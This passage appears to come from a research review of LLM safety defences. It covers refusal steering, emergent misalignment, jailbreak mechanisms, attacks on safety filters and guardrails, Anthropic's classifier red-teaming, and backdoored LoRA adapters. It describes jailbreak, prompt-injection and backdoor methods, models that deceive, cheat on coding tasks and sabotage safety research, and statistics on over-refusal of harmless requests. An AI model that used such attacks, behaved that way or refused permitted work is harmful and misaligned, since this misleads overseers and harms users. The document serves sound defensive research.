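Siu and colleagues came closest to comparing the same model at different levels of alignment. They studied five weakly aligned models. In three of them, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the team had suppressed refusals by intervening on the refusal direction. The other two were versions of Llama-3.1-8B that the open-source community had fine-tuned to comply with everything. The team estimated a new direction in each model and used it to steer the model back towards refusal.

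Steering at the lowest strength reduced attack success by 10–20% and caused few extra refusals of harmless requests. Stronger steering had erratic effects. Gemma gave more harmful answers than it did without steering, and one of the fine-tuned Llama models returned to roughly its original level of harmfulness.

In another of Siu and colleagues' tests, the same kind of steering at the lowest strength made the unmodified Llama, Qwen and Gemma models refuse between 95% and 98% of harmless requests. Steering therefore strongly affected the aligned models but had a small, unpredictable effect on the weakened ones, much as West and Aydin expected.

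This is the best support for the paradox among these studies, but it is indirect. In three of the five weak models, the team had suppressed the same direction that it then tried to use for steering, so a weak response is unsurprising. The team also steered the weak models towards good behaviour, while the paradox is about how easily someone can make a model behave badly. A weakly aligned model might respond little to steering towards refusal and still be easy to steer towards misbehaviour.

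### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the degree of alignment while holding the rest of the model fixed. A team could do this by giving one pretrained model safety training and saving a copy at several stages, say after 200, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 training examples. The team would estimate the refusal direction in each copy from the same prompts, then find the smallest push along that direction that made the copy comply with half of the harmful requests it normally refused.

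The team should count only requests that the copy refused before the push. Suppose an early copy refuses 60% of harmful requests, a late copy refuses 98%, and the same push lowers both rates to 10%. The push then overcomes 83% of the early copy's refusals and 90% of the late copy's. Counting all requests would make the late copy look far easier to turn, because attack success rises by 50 percentage points in the early copy and by 88 in the late one.

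If the paradox holds, the required push should become smaller as safety training continues, or do less damage to the model's other abilities. If safety training mainly widens the gap, the required push should become larger, as in the toy model. To measure damage to other abilities, the team would need to test the model on unrelated tasks at every stage. They could also try random pushes of the same size to see how much of the effect depends on direction, and repeat the training from different random starting points to see how much is due to chance.

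### Narrow training that spreads

An attacker can also change a model's behaviour by training it further, and a developer can do the same by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues reported that a previously well-behaved model, after training on code with security flaws, also deceived users, gave malicious advice and in one case praised the Nazis. Broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

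Other groups have since found the same effect, and Evans described some of their results in an interview with Qureshi (2026). In OpenAI's study, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". Anthropic trained a model in a realistic setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model then tried to sabotage safety research when the company used it on a real codebase.

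Some of this looks like a reversal along a learned direction. The models kept their skills while their aims changed, and researchers have found directions inside models along which traits such as maliciousness increase or decrease. Evans also expects that training on very ethical behaviour in one narrow area would improve behaviour elsewhere.

Evans has a different explanation. He thinks the model is playing a character, and that training changes what that character is like. Pretraining data contains few characters who sabotage code but are otherwise kind and honest. A generally malicious character also fits the examples of sabotaged code, and is much more common in that data. Evans stresses that researchers don't yet have a full explanation.

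One of his team's experiments is hard to describe as a simple reversal. The team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes and life, such as a favourite soup or composer. Together the facts matched Adolf Hitler, whom the training data never named. The model then gave its name as Hitler, correctly gave his mother's name and expressed his political views. Reversing the distinction between good and bad might make a model malicious, but it wouldn't make the model identify as Hitler in particular.

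Another experiment shows that the change can depend on the subject. The team trained a model on a mix of ordinary recipes and seafood recipes that contained poisonous ingredients. The model then gave sensible advice about making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. The mechanism could still involve a shift along one direction, if the model had learned to make that shift only when the subject was the sea.

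If the malicious characters come from pretraining, alignment training didn't create them, which weakens the case for the paradox. Alignment may still make it easier to switch from one character to another. The existing results don't settle this, and Evans says researchers don't understand well how the effect varies even with a model's size and ability. Researchers could test this by training the saved copies from the missing experiment on the same flawed code and comparing how far the bad behaviour spreads in each.

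In the seafood experiment, adding good data, a common remedy, left a model that passed ordinary safety tests and misbehaved only in a context few testers would think to check. The Hitler result shows that developers can't rely on inspecting training examples one at a time either. This matters most when someone else supplies the data.

### Tying refusal to recognition

Developers can also try to change how a model represents harmfulness and refusal so that attackers find it harder to separate the two. Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, trains the model to represent them together.

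Chua and colleagues built on an earlier finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. They measured harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and refusal at the tokens that follow, just before the model begins its answer. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, so a prompt can affect one without the other.

Successful jailbreaks used this separation in different ways. Giving the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, while rewording the request lowered the harmfulness signal instead. Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. In the persona and rewording attacks, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its answer, but too late to change the response.

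HARC trains a LoRA adapter to make both signals strong whenever a prompt is harmful. For each harmful prompt, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions, and m is a target that Chua and colleagues set at 0.5. If p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, training pushes both signals to zero or below. Another term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

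HARC's loss is the sum of two parts, one for recognition and one for refusal. Nothing in the formula makes refusal follow from recognition, so HARC relies on the model learning to connect them from many examples where they occur together.

Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers to four kinds of attack, and rescaled the scores to run from 0 (a proper refusal) to 1 (full compliance). HARC lowered the average score from 0.43 to 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.63 to 0.13 for Qwen-2.5-7B. It also reduced false refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 10.9% to 3.5% for Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% for Qwen. The models' general abilities were almost unchanged.

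Two of the other defences made the models less harmful but increased false refusals. RepBend lowered Qwen's harmfulness score to 0.02, but the model then refused every harmless request in the test. Ordinary refusal training on the same harmful and harmless prompts as HARC lowered Llama's score to 0.16, but more than doubled its false refusals, to 23.9%.

HARC's advantage in false refusals disappeared in larger models. In Qwen-2.5-72B, it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.52 to 0.15 but raised false refusals from 0.4% to 3.5% on XSTest and from 2.7% to 14.8% on a second benchmark. Attacks hidden in code remained a problem at every size. In the two smaller models, HARC reduced the score for these attacks only from 0.35 to 0.29 in one and from 0.42 to 0.34 in the other, because it strengthens an existing signal and these attacks leave very little of it.

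HARC is meant to stop attackers who can only write prompts. Chua and colleagues also tried to train the protection away, as an attacker with access to the model's weights could, and about 160 harmful examples were enough. They attribute this to HARC changing only a small part of the model's internal space, which preserves its other abilities but leaves an attacker less to undo. This is close to West and Aydin's reasoning, since a more precise safety change should be easier to reverse precisely. But ordinary refusal training failed after a similar number of examples, so the test doesn't show that HARC's precision made it easier to remove.

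HARC also does not ensure that removing a model's safety would make it less capable. It ties refusal to the recognition of harm, but a model may not need to recognize harm to answer a chemistry question. An attacker could therefore remove both refusal and harm recognition while preserving the model's ability to answer chemistry questions.

### Refusing later in the answer

Xiangyu Qi and others, whom Chua and colleagues cite, found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so an attack that gets a model past "I'm sorry" may meet little resistance. Developers can train the model to refuse at later points too. HARC similarly applies its loss to the average activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer, as well as to the prompt.

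Training on the answer alone and training on the prompt alone gave similar protection in Llama, with average harmfulness scores of 0.113 and 0.120 on three attacks. The answer-only version did better against requests hidden in code (0.22 compared with 0.27), but it refused twice as many harmless requests. In Qwen, training on the prompt alone gave better protection.

In both models, combining the two protected no better on average than the better single version. It did give the lowest rate of false refusals, at 2.6% for Qwen compared with 5.7% for training on the prompt alone. In these tests, the main benefit of extending the training into the answer was fewer refusals of harmless requests. The experiments don't show whether training on much later parts of an answer would protect better against attacks that begin harmlessly and then turn harmful.

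### Training against simulated attacks

Defences also often fail against attacks missing from their training data, a weakness that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) address in *Steering Beyond the Support*. When they trained an existing steering defence on one type of jailbreak, it protected much less well against most of the others. Their solution simulates the effects of jailbreaks on a model's activations and uses no real jailbreaks in training.

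The method adds a small network that corrects the model's activations while it runs, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The program starts with activations from harmful requests that the model refuses. It searches for changes that would make the model comply and that the small network can't easily correct.
2. The program trains the small network to push these altered activations back towards refusal, while leaving the activations of harmless requests alone.

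As training continued, the simulated activations covered more of the space that real jailbreaks occupy, and the defence improved. Chen and colleagues say the overlap likely explains the improvement but isn't formal proof of the cause.

The table compares the results with those for HARC. Both harmfulness scores run from 0 to 100, but the attacks, scoring methods and harmless requests differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

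| Defence | Model | Harmfulness under attack, before and after | False refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARC | Llama-3.1-8B | 43 → 9 | 10.9% → 3.5% |
| HARC | Qwen-2.5-7B | 63 → 13 | 9.1% → 2.6% |
| HARC | Llama-3.1-70B | 62 → 6 | 4.8% → 6.5% |
| HARC | Qwen-2.5-72B | 52 → 15 | 0.4% → 3.5% |
| Simulated attacks | Llama-3-8B | 15 → 4 | 7.4% → 16.6% |
| Simulated attacks | Mistral-v2-7B | 60 → 5 | 1.7% → 20.7% |
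| Simulated attacks | Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 → 4 | 4.6% → 23.3% |

Chen and colleagues measured false refusals on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests close to the boundary of what models should refuse. Their method causes a large increase in false refusals, though the four other defences they tested did worse. One of them, Circuit Breakers, made Mistral refuse 83.3% of these requests. The true rate of false refusals with their method may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because they also took 500 training examples from OR-Bench, and the network may have learned the style of its questions.

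Unlike Chua and colleagues, they tested attackers who adapt to the defence. On Mistral, the harmfulness score for one type of attack was 63.3 without the defence and 7.1 with it. The score rose to 12.6 when the attacker optimised the prompt against the protected model, and to 15.5 when the attacker also had access to the small network and searched for prompts that would be hard for it to correct. The defence therefore kept most of its effect, but the test covered only one model and one family of attacks. The attacker could also change only the prompt, whereas anyone running their own copy of the model could leave the small network out.

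## Whether safety filters can avoid adding a new target

Jailbreaks exploit a safety filter's false negatives, the harmful messages it lets through. Attackers can also exploit its false positives. If an attacker can make the filter mistake another user's ordinary requests for dangerous ones, that user loses access to the system, which security researchers call denial of service. The attack relies on the same blocking that makes the filter useful, so it wouldn't work on a system that never refuses anything.

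### Blocking harmless requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this attack on Llama Guard, Meta's series of open-weight safety filters. They assumed that the attacker can insert a short piece of text into the template that a user's software wraps around every request, for example by exploiting a bug in the software or offering people a useful-looking template to download. When the user types an ordinary question, the filter reads it together with the added text.

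In the test, adding about 30 characters of text to harmless questions about subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of them. The added text contained no openly dangerous request, so a user who glanced at the template might not notice anything wrong.

Newer versions of Llama Guard did worse than the first. When the added text always came at the end of the request, the first version wrongly blocked 96.3% of requests and the third blocked 98.8%. When the text appeared at a random position, the first blocked 53.5% and the third 83.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers had paid too little attention to false positives of this kind.

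These attacks used the filter's weights. An attacker who could only send queries made Llama Guard 3 block between 51% and 87% of harmless requests, depending on where the attacker inserted the text. The same kind of attack made GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024, block under 16%. Text prepared against Llama Guard 3 and reused on GPT-4o made it block 0.7%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons better and is less affected by meaningless text, but they didn't test this. GPT-4o also differs from Llama Guard 3 in size, training and purpose, and any of these differences could explain the result. GPT-4o is a chatbot that sometimes refuses, while Llama Guard 3 has to label every message safe or unsafe.

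Two existing defences were also tested on the Llama Guard filters and an older chat model. One makes random changes to the text, and the other adds protective text. Both reduced the attack's success, but they also cut the share of harmful content detected to below 30% and raised false positives on ordinary requests above 10%, which makes a filter hardly worth running.

Better training might make filters ignore odd strings of words, but even a perfect filter would leave one version of the attack. Someone who can add text to a user's request could add an openly dangerous question, and a filter that checks the whole message would be right to block it. The user could discover this version more easily, though. To prevent it, the system would need a record that the user didn't write the added text, which is the kind of information CaMeL tracks. It could then drop that text and answer the rest.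 Exempting templates from filtering wouldn't work, because a user who wanted help with a weapon would put the request in the template.

The attacker also needs access to the user's software, and someone with that access can often do worse things. Zhang and colleagues reply that a few odd words in a template are harder to notice than a crashed program. They recommend ordinary protection against phishing and software bugs, and a manual check when a user sees an unusual number of refusals.

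Some filters block too much even when nobody attacks them. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection on harmless writing about computer security. When required to score at least 0.95 on F1, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, every design wrongly flagged well over 10% of the harmless texts from outside sources.

Changing the threshold didn't solve this, because the strongest detector was highly confident in its mistakes. Training on additional harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on texts curated by the benchmark's makers, but left most of the false alarms on outside texts. *PIDS-Bench* hypothesizes that detectors react to security vocabulary rather than to actual attempts to override instructions. If so, an attacker who wanted to cause false alarms could easily start by adding such vocabulary to harmless text.

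### Keeping a guardrail busy

Agent developers increasingly use a full language model as the filter, usually called a guardrail. The guardrail reads each proposed action and the material the agent has seen, writes an analysis and gives a verdict. This helps with dangers that depend on context, such as a payment that is fine in one task and suspicious in another, but the agent has to wait for the verdict before it acts.

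Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, showed that an attacker can make a guardrail keep analysing far longer than it needs to just by planting text in a web page, file or message that an agent will read. Guardrails learn to work through a structured assessment, and they treated the planted text as more of the assessment to complete.

In tests on eight models, the guardrails wrote 13 to 63 times as much as usual. Six earlier methods for slowing down language models increased the output of one of these guardrails by at most 20%. In a system of cooperating agents, one check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal. When agents shared a guardrail, a single poisoned document kept the other agents waiting for about two minutes and cut the system's throughput by 23%.

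The obvious remedy is a time limit, but the developer then has to decide whether to allow or block an action when its check times out. Zhou and colleagues tried both options on ten online shopping tasks with a limit of 30 seconds. When the system allowed actions after a timeout, the agent completed six tasks, compared with five without any attack. In one of the six, ten checks timed out and the agent submitted a payment that the guardrail had not reviewed. When the system blocked actions after a timeout, it stopped 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. Ten tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions from the completion rates, but the unreviewed payment and the blocked actions are the failures one would expect.

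A better guardrail might detect the attack. Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable models do worse against it because they follow the planted structure more closely, but their results are mixed. In a test with web pages, the attack multiplied delays by 27.6 for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and by only 6.9 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

The vulnerability depends more clearly on how much the guardrail writes. One guardrail for desktop agents had been trained to give very short verdicts, which protected it from attacks that used only planted text. The researchers got an eighteenfold increase only by forcing the model to continue past the point where it would have stopped, which an attacker who can only publish a web page can't do. A classifier that returns a score without writing any analysis gives an attacker no output to lengthen. But it also does less reasoning, and the impossibility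 theorems about hidden requests apply to a filter with far less computation than the model it guards.

### What a refusal reveals

An attacker can also learn from what a filter blocks. *AdVersarial* (2018) describes an early case involving ad blockers that use image classifiers to recognise advertisements. A website can show a harmless picture that the classifier misclassifies as an advertisement. If the picture disappears, the site's operator can tell that the visitor uses an ad blocker.

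Language models have had a more serious version of this problem. To protect privacy or copyright, some systems compare each answer with the model's training data and block exact copies. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) found that such a filter can reveal what it is supposed to hide, because an attacker who sees a passage blocked learns that it was in the training data. The researchers could infer this almost perfectly, and used the method to find the date when the training data for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, ended.

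They also recovered private cryptographic keys from the training data of a publicly available language model, including keys that the model had not memorised and so couldn't have revealed by itself. The filter had access to information that the model lacked, and its refusals leaked some of it.

A filter that blocks text exactly when it appears in the training data also reveals whether a given text is in that data. Capability and vulnerability are strictly coupled here, because a more accurate filter reveals this more reliably. A developer could make the filter less revealing by having it sometimes block other text, but it would then block more harmless answers.

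A filter can also leak information about other users. Some systems compare queries from many accounts to detect attacks spread across them. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker could send carefully chosen queries and learn from the refusals what other people had asked. A filter that checked each query separately would avoid this leak but miss attacks spread across accounts.

Filters that look for dangerous content don't normally compare answers with a list of secrets, so these results don't directly apply to them. But an attacker can still learn from their refusals which wordings fail. The query-only attacks on Llama Guard 3 relied on that feedback, and so does anyone who rewrites a jailbreak until it works. A developer can limit the number of attempts but can't easily hide refusals, because a user whose harmless question has been refused needs to know it.

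### Anthropic's second generation of classifiers

The best evidence that a filter can become safer without refusing more comes from Constitutional Classifiers++, the newer Anthropic system. Cunningham and colleagues began by attacking the older design, in which one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer. Some attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering a harmful request among innocent material. Others got past the answer classifier by having the model reply in coded language that looked harmless without the question.

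These attacks made the model's answers less useful to the attacker. The team tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried the team because it suggests that someone could find an attack that does less damage.

The first change was to have one classifier judge the whole exchange. It reads the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it, so coded language appears next to the question that gives it meaning. This classifier was harder to get past, but the system needed 50% more computation than its predecessor.

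To reduce computation, a smaller classifier screens exchanges first. When it flags an exchange, it passes it to a larger classifier for a decision instead of refusing. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without users noticing. In the first version of this design, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

The final system replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe on the model's own activations. In the team's example, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. Training the probe was difficult because harmful exchanges often start innocently and the training labels apply only to whole exchanges. The team therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most suspicious stretches the most weight, which makes a single odd word less likely to cause a refusal.

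The probe also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier, so the two work better together than either does alone. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system judges those exchanges by a combined score:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Each z is a score before the system converts it into a probability. An attacker now has to either find wording that keeps the weighted total of these scores low or stop the probe from passing the exchange on.

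The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computation, compared with the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Refusals per million exchanges in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 730 |
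| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 380 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 360 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 500 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, far less than the first generation did. It gives the new refusal rate as 0.05%, compared with the 0.38% originally published.

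That comparison probably overstates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 730 exchanges per million, so the fall to 500 is a reduction of about a third. The final system refuses more exchanges than either of the two designs before it. It refuses 140 more per million than the two-stage classifiers, though it needs only about an eighth of the computation. The team found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so some of the extra refusals may affect scientists.

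### How much the attack tests show

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak, defined as a method that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the usual detail.

Anthropic built the system, ran the study and employs everyone who wrote the paper. Cunningham and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed conference, but reviewers don't normally repeat thousands of hours of attacks. The paper thanks the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for attacking various versions of the system, but it doesn't report their results separately.

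A footnote reports that expert attackers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Testers in the programme had found none that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. The programme's failure to find one in the final system is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the people most able to find one may not have taken part.

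The counts are also small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attack queries would turn up between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate of 13 in 695,000. This result is firmer, but some of the difference could still come from changes in the questions, the rewards and the models being protected.

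Anthropic claims in its summary that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. This may be true of the attacks the team tried. But Chua and colleagues found that rewording a request, or hiding it in computer code, could weaken the internal signal of harmfulness in open-weight models, so a probe that relies on such a signal could miss the request.

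A filter also adds software that can go wrong. During development, the team found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks even when the classifiers worked. These bugs don't make the system worse than an unfiltered one, but a company that trusts the filter enough to connect its model to dangerous material has more to lose when the filter fails.

The study didn't test whether an attacker could make the system block harmless requests. Its design should help against text that fools only the probe, because the exchange would go to the second stage, where the classifier might still clear it. The attacker could also try to raise the overhead by sending everything to that stage. If the second stage accounts for nearly all of the 1% overhead and normally handles 5.5% of traffic, having it check everything would raise the overhead to about 18%, far less than the increases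 Zhou and colleagues measured in guardrails that write long analyses.

### Whether filters reach a harm floor

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that ordinary alignment training and a filter with limited resources can't reduce harmful answers to zero. They reason that alignment training makes harmful answers less likely without making any of them impossible, and that a filter that can check only so many answers will sometimes let a harmful one through. They call the remaining harm a "harm floor".

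In one experiment, simple filters sampled up to 64 answers to each prompt and chose one. The best combination of model and filter used a model with 120 billion parameters. With it, 24% of the chosen answers were harmful when the filter had one answer to choose from, 12% when it had 16, and 9% when it had 64. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the best figures were 42%, 28% and 26%.

Dutt and colleagues describe this as a plateau above zero. The improvement slowed, but all nine combinations of model and filter in their main results improved again between 16 and 64 answers. In the best case, that step removed a quarter of the remaining harm. The data therefore don't show where the decline in harm would end.

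Their theory doesn't establish a fixed minimum for harm either. It gives a minimum above zero for each filter budget, but that minimum can shrink as the budget grows. In one theorem, the bound is proportional to d/m, where d measures how complicated the boundary of harmful behaviour is and m is the number of queries the filter may make, so doubling m halves the bound.

The filters in the experiment were also weak. Most relied mainly on keywords, along with features such as answer length. The strongest filter added further checks and still let some harmful answers through, but the study didn't test a trained classifier like those Anthropic uses. Much of the harmful material that got through looked educational or came with disclaimers. A classifier that assesses meaning might catch more of it. The final scores also used keyword rules to decide which answers were harmful, so some of this material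 might have been misjudged.

The filters also had to release one of the answers they sampled, whereas many real filters can withhold every answer. Dutt and colleagues didn't measure false positives, and they say their figures are not definitive lower limits for other safety systems. Their results are better evidence about keyword filters than about filters in general.

### Missed attacks and induced false positives

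Most filters compute a score and block whatever exceeds a threshold. An attacker can try to get a harmful message through or to get a harmless one blocked, and an example with invented numbers shows how these two attacks are related. Suppose scores are centred on 0 for harmless messages and 5 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and an attacker can shift a message's score by 2 in either direction.

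| Filter | Harmless messages blocked without an attack | Harmful messages missed under attack | Harmless messages blocked under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres 5 apart, threshold 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 31% |
| Centres 5 apart, threshold 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 69% |
| Centres 7 apart, threshold 3.5 | 0.02% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Lowering the threshold makes the filter miss fewer attacks, but it also makes it much easier for someone to deny service to other users. A filter that better separates attacks from harmless prompts can reduce both missed attacks and wrongful blocks. In practice, attackers have more power to evade the filter than to trigger it against others, because a jailbreaker writes the whole prompt, while someone who wants to block another user can usually add only a little text.

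Anthropic's results partly resemble the improvement in the last row. When Anthropic replaced two separate classifiers with one that judged the whole exchange, the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by about half and refusals in real traffic fell from 730 to 380 per million. The single classifier used more computation than the original pair, but later designs used less. This is reasonable evidence that missed attacks and ordinary false positives can fall together, though it comes from a developer testing its own product.

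The two defences that Zhang and colleagues tried made it harder for an attacker to cause false positives in Llama Guard, but also made it miss most harmful content. Their test of missed content didn't include jailbreaks designed to get past the defended filter, while Anthropic's testers, working on a different filter, tried only to get harmful answers out. So none of these studies shows both attacks becoming less successful against the same filter.

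Any component that can refuse a request can also refuse the wrong one, so blocking always carries some risk of denial of service. Designers can reduce that risk by having the system track who wrote each part of a message, send doubtful cases for a second check before refusing them, and limit how long a check can take.

Researchers could measure both weaknesses together with existing methods. In 2018, *AdVersarial* tested ad-blocking image classifiers against attacks that evade detection and attacks that cause false detections. A company that already pays people to find jailbreaks could also pay them to find short, innocent-looking text that makes its filter refuse harmless chemistry questions. It could then report both results at the filter threshold it uses in production.

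## Whether adapters that are safe alone stay safe together

Developers usually build their own safety filters, but many users get their adapters from strangers. Someone who wants a language model to solve mathematics problems in the style of Shakespeare can do this without training it. They can download one adapter for mathematics and another for style, made by people who may never have heard of each other, and add both to the same base model.

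Adapter sharing has grown quickly. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, had more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024. By May 2026, public sites held hundreds of thousands, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). People also share adapters for image models on a site called Civitai, where a single popular adapter can reach hundreds of thousands of downloads or more (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *When LoRA Betrays*).

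Installing an adapter is much like installing a program. The adapter's numbers can't open a file or send a message by themselves, but they change how the model behaves, and the model may have permission to do both. Nobody can read an adapter the way a programmer reads source code, because the correction to a single matrix can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers with no individual meaning. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* that no recognised body certifies adapters and that users can rarely verify who made one.

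Adapters can make a model unsafe in three ways. An adapter's maker may accidentally weaken the model's refusals or deliberately plant a hidden trigger. Several adapters may also pass every test separately but make the model unsafe together. A batch of ordinary harmful requests is enough to expose accidental weakening, but a trigger goes unnoticed until someone uses it, and a harmful combination goes unnoticed until someone loads the whole set.

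### Safety lost by accident

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training even when the person doing it doesn't intend to. Later researchers found that the choice of harmless examples matters. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), one team chose harmless examples that the model represented similarly to harmful ones, and training on them weakened its safety.

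*Safety Offset Learning* examines harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. A model trained to answer them may also learn to answer harmful requests. Adapter makers have good reason to do this training, because users complain about needless refusals. The improvement and the damage could both come from the model learning the same thing, which would be a real case of coupling.

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) includes a control test that suggests how large the effect could be. Ding added an ordinary coding adapter to Llama3-8B and sent the model requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The share that the model answered harmfully rose from 5.6% to 16.0%, though nobody had designed the adapter to do this. The adapter had not made the model more willing to answer everything, since refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 1.3% to 2.1%.

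One adapter on one model can't show how common such losses are. But a user who installed it for help with programming would have had no reason to test for them.

### Triggers in a single adapter

Lelle studied an adapter that turned a small Qwen model into a detector of prompt injections, which a developer might download for protection. Lelle trained versions with a hidden trigger, a citation of a particular internet standard. In the most reliable versions, putting that citation in front of an attack made the detector label it harmless every time. On ordinary messages, the detector was right about 95% of the time, much like a detector without the trigger, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

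The trigger also worked in forms that Lelle had not used in training. An average of 96% of attacks got past the most heavily poisoned adapter when they cited other standards in the same series, compared with only 17% when they used similar-looking citations of other bodies' standards. A tester who tried technical citations in general could easily miss the ones that act as triggers.

Lyu and colleagues planted triggers in adapters for image generators, so that adding a common adjective to a prompt could replace the expected picture with one the attacker had chosen. Their attack succeeded up to 99.8% of the time. Without the trigger, the adapters produced images about as good as those from clean adapters.

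A tester can search for an unknown trigger by putting many candidate phrases in front of known attacks and checking whether any phrase lets unusually many through. Lelle tried this on 30 poisoned adapters and 4 clean ones. The test flagged all 30 poisoned adapters when the candidates included phrases similar to the trigger. Without such phrases, it flagged 25 or 26, depending on how Lelle summarised the results. The poisoned adapters it missed all had backdoors that worked only some of the time.

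Lelle reports no false alarms, but only because the threshold was set just high enough to clear the four clean adapters. Even with a threshold chosen in advance, zero false alarms on four adapters would be consistent with a true rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence. How well the search works also depends on the attacker's trigger phrase. With a trigger made of common English words, one of Lelle's two summary statistics failed completely when the list contained nothing close to that trigger.

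### Reading the weights

A tester can look for a backdoor in an adapter's weights without knowing the phrase that triggers it. Sun and colleagues assembled 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier to tell them apart from their weights alone. It was right 99% of the time on adapters for classification tasks and 100% on adapters that generate text, and it also recognised types of attack that were not in its training data.

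Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use a simpler method that shows what such a classifier may be picking up. In an adapter of rank r, each of the correction's r independent directions has a strength, called a singular value. One of their measurements is the share of the total strength that belongs to the strongest direction:

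E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

E is 0.75 if the strengths are 6, 1 and 1, and 0.375 if they are 3, 3 and 2. A backdoor tends to concentrate the correction in few directions because linking one trigger to one response is simple to learn. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take five measurements of this kind from each of four matrices and combine all 20 into a score.

They tested the score on three families of models, with 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters in each, and it made no mistakes. However, the poisoned adapters used the same two types of trigger as the adapters used to calibrate the detector. Each new family of models also needs its own calibration, for which they used 500 labelled adapters. They assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and acknowledge that one who did could try to spread the malicious change over more directions.

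Lelle's results show why the calibration matters. A single statistic computed from the weights perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its score fell from 1.0 to 0.65, where random guessing would score 0.5. The test with candidate phrases also worked on the larger model without adjustment.

False alarms matter more when poisoned adapters are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 adapters on a site are poisoned, and that a detector catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the clean ones. About 100 of the 110 adapters it flags would be clean. If a detector raises no false alarms in a test on 50 clean adapters, its false alarm rate could still be 1%, or even 5%.

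Removing a backdoor has proved harder than detecting one. Sun and colleagues had their best result with fine-mixing, which blends the suspect weights with clean ones and cut a trigger's success rate from 100% to 7.2%. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to repair the model without changing its weights. They compare the model's refusal direction before and after the adapter is added, then steer the activations back towards the original while the model runs.

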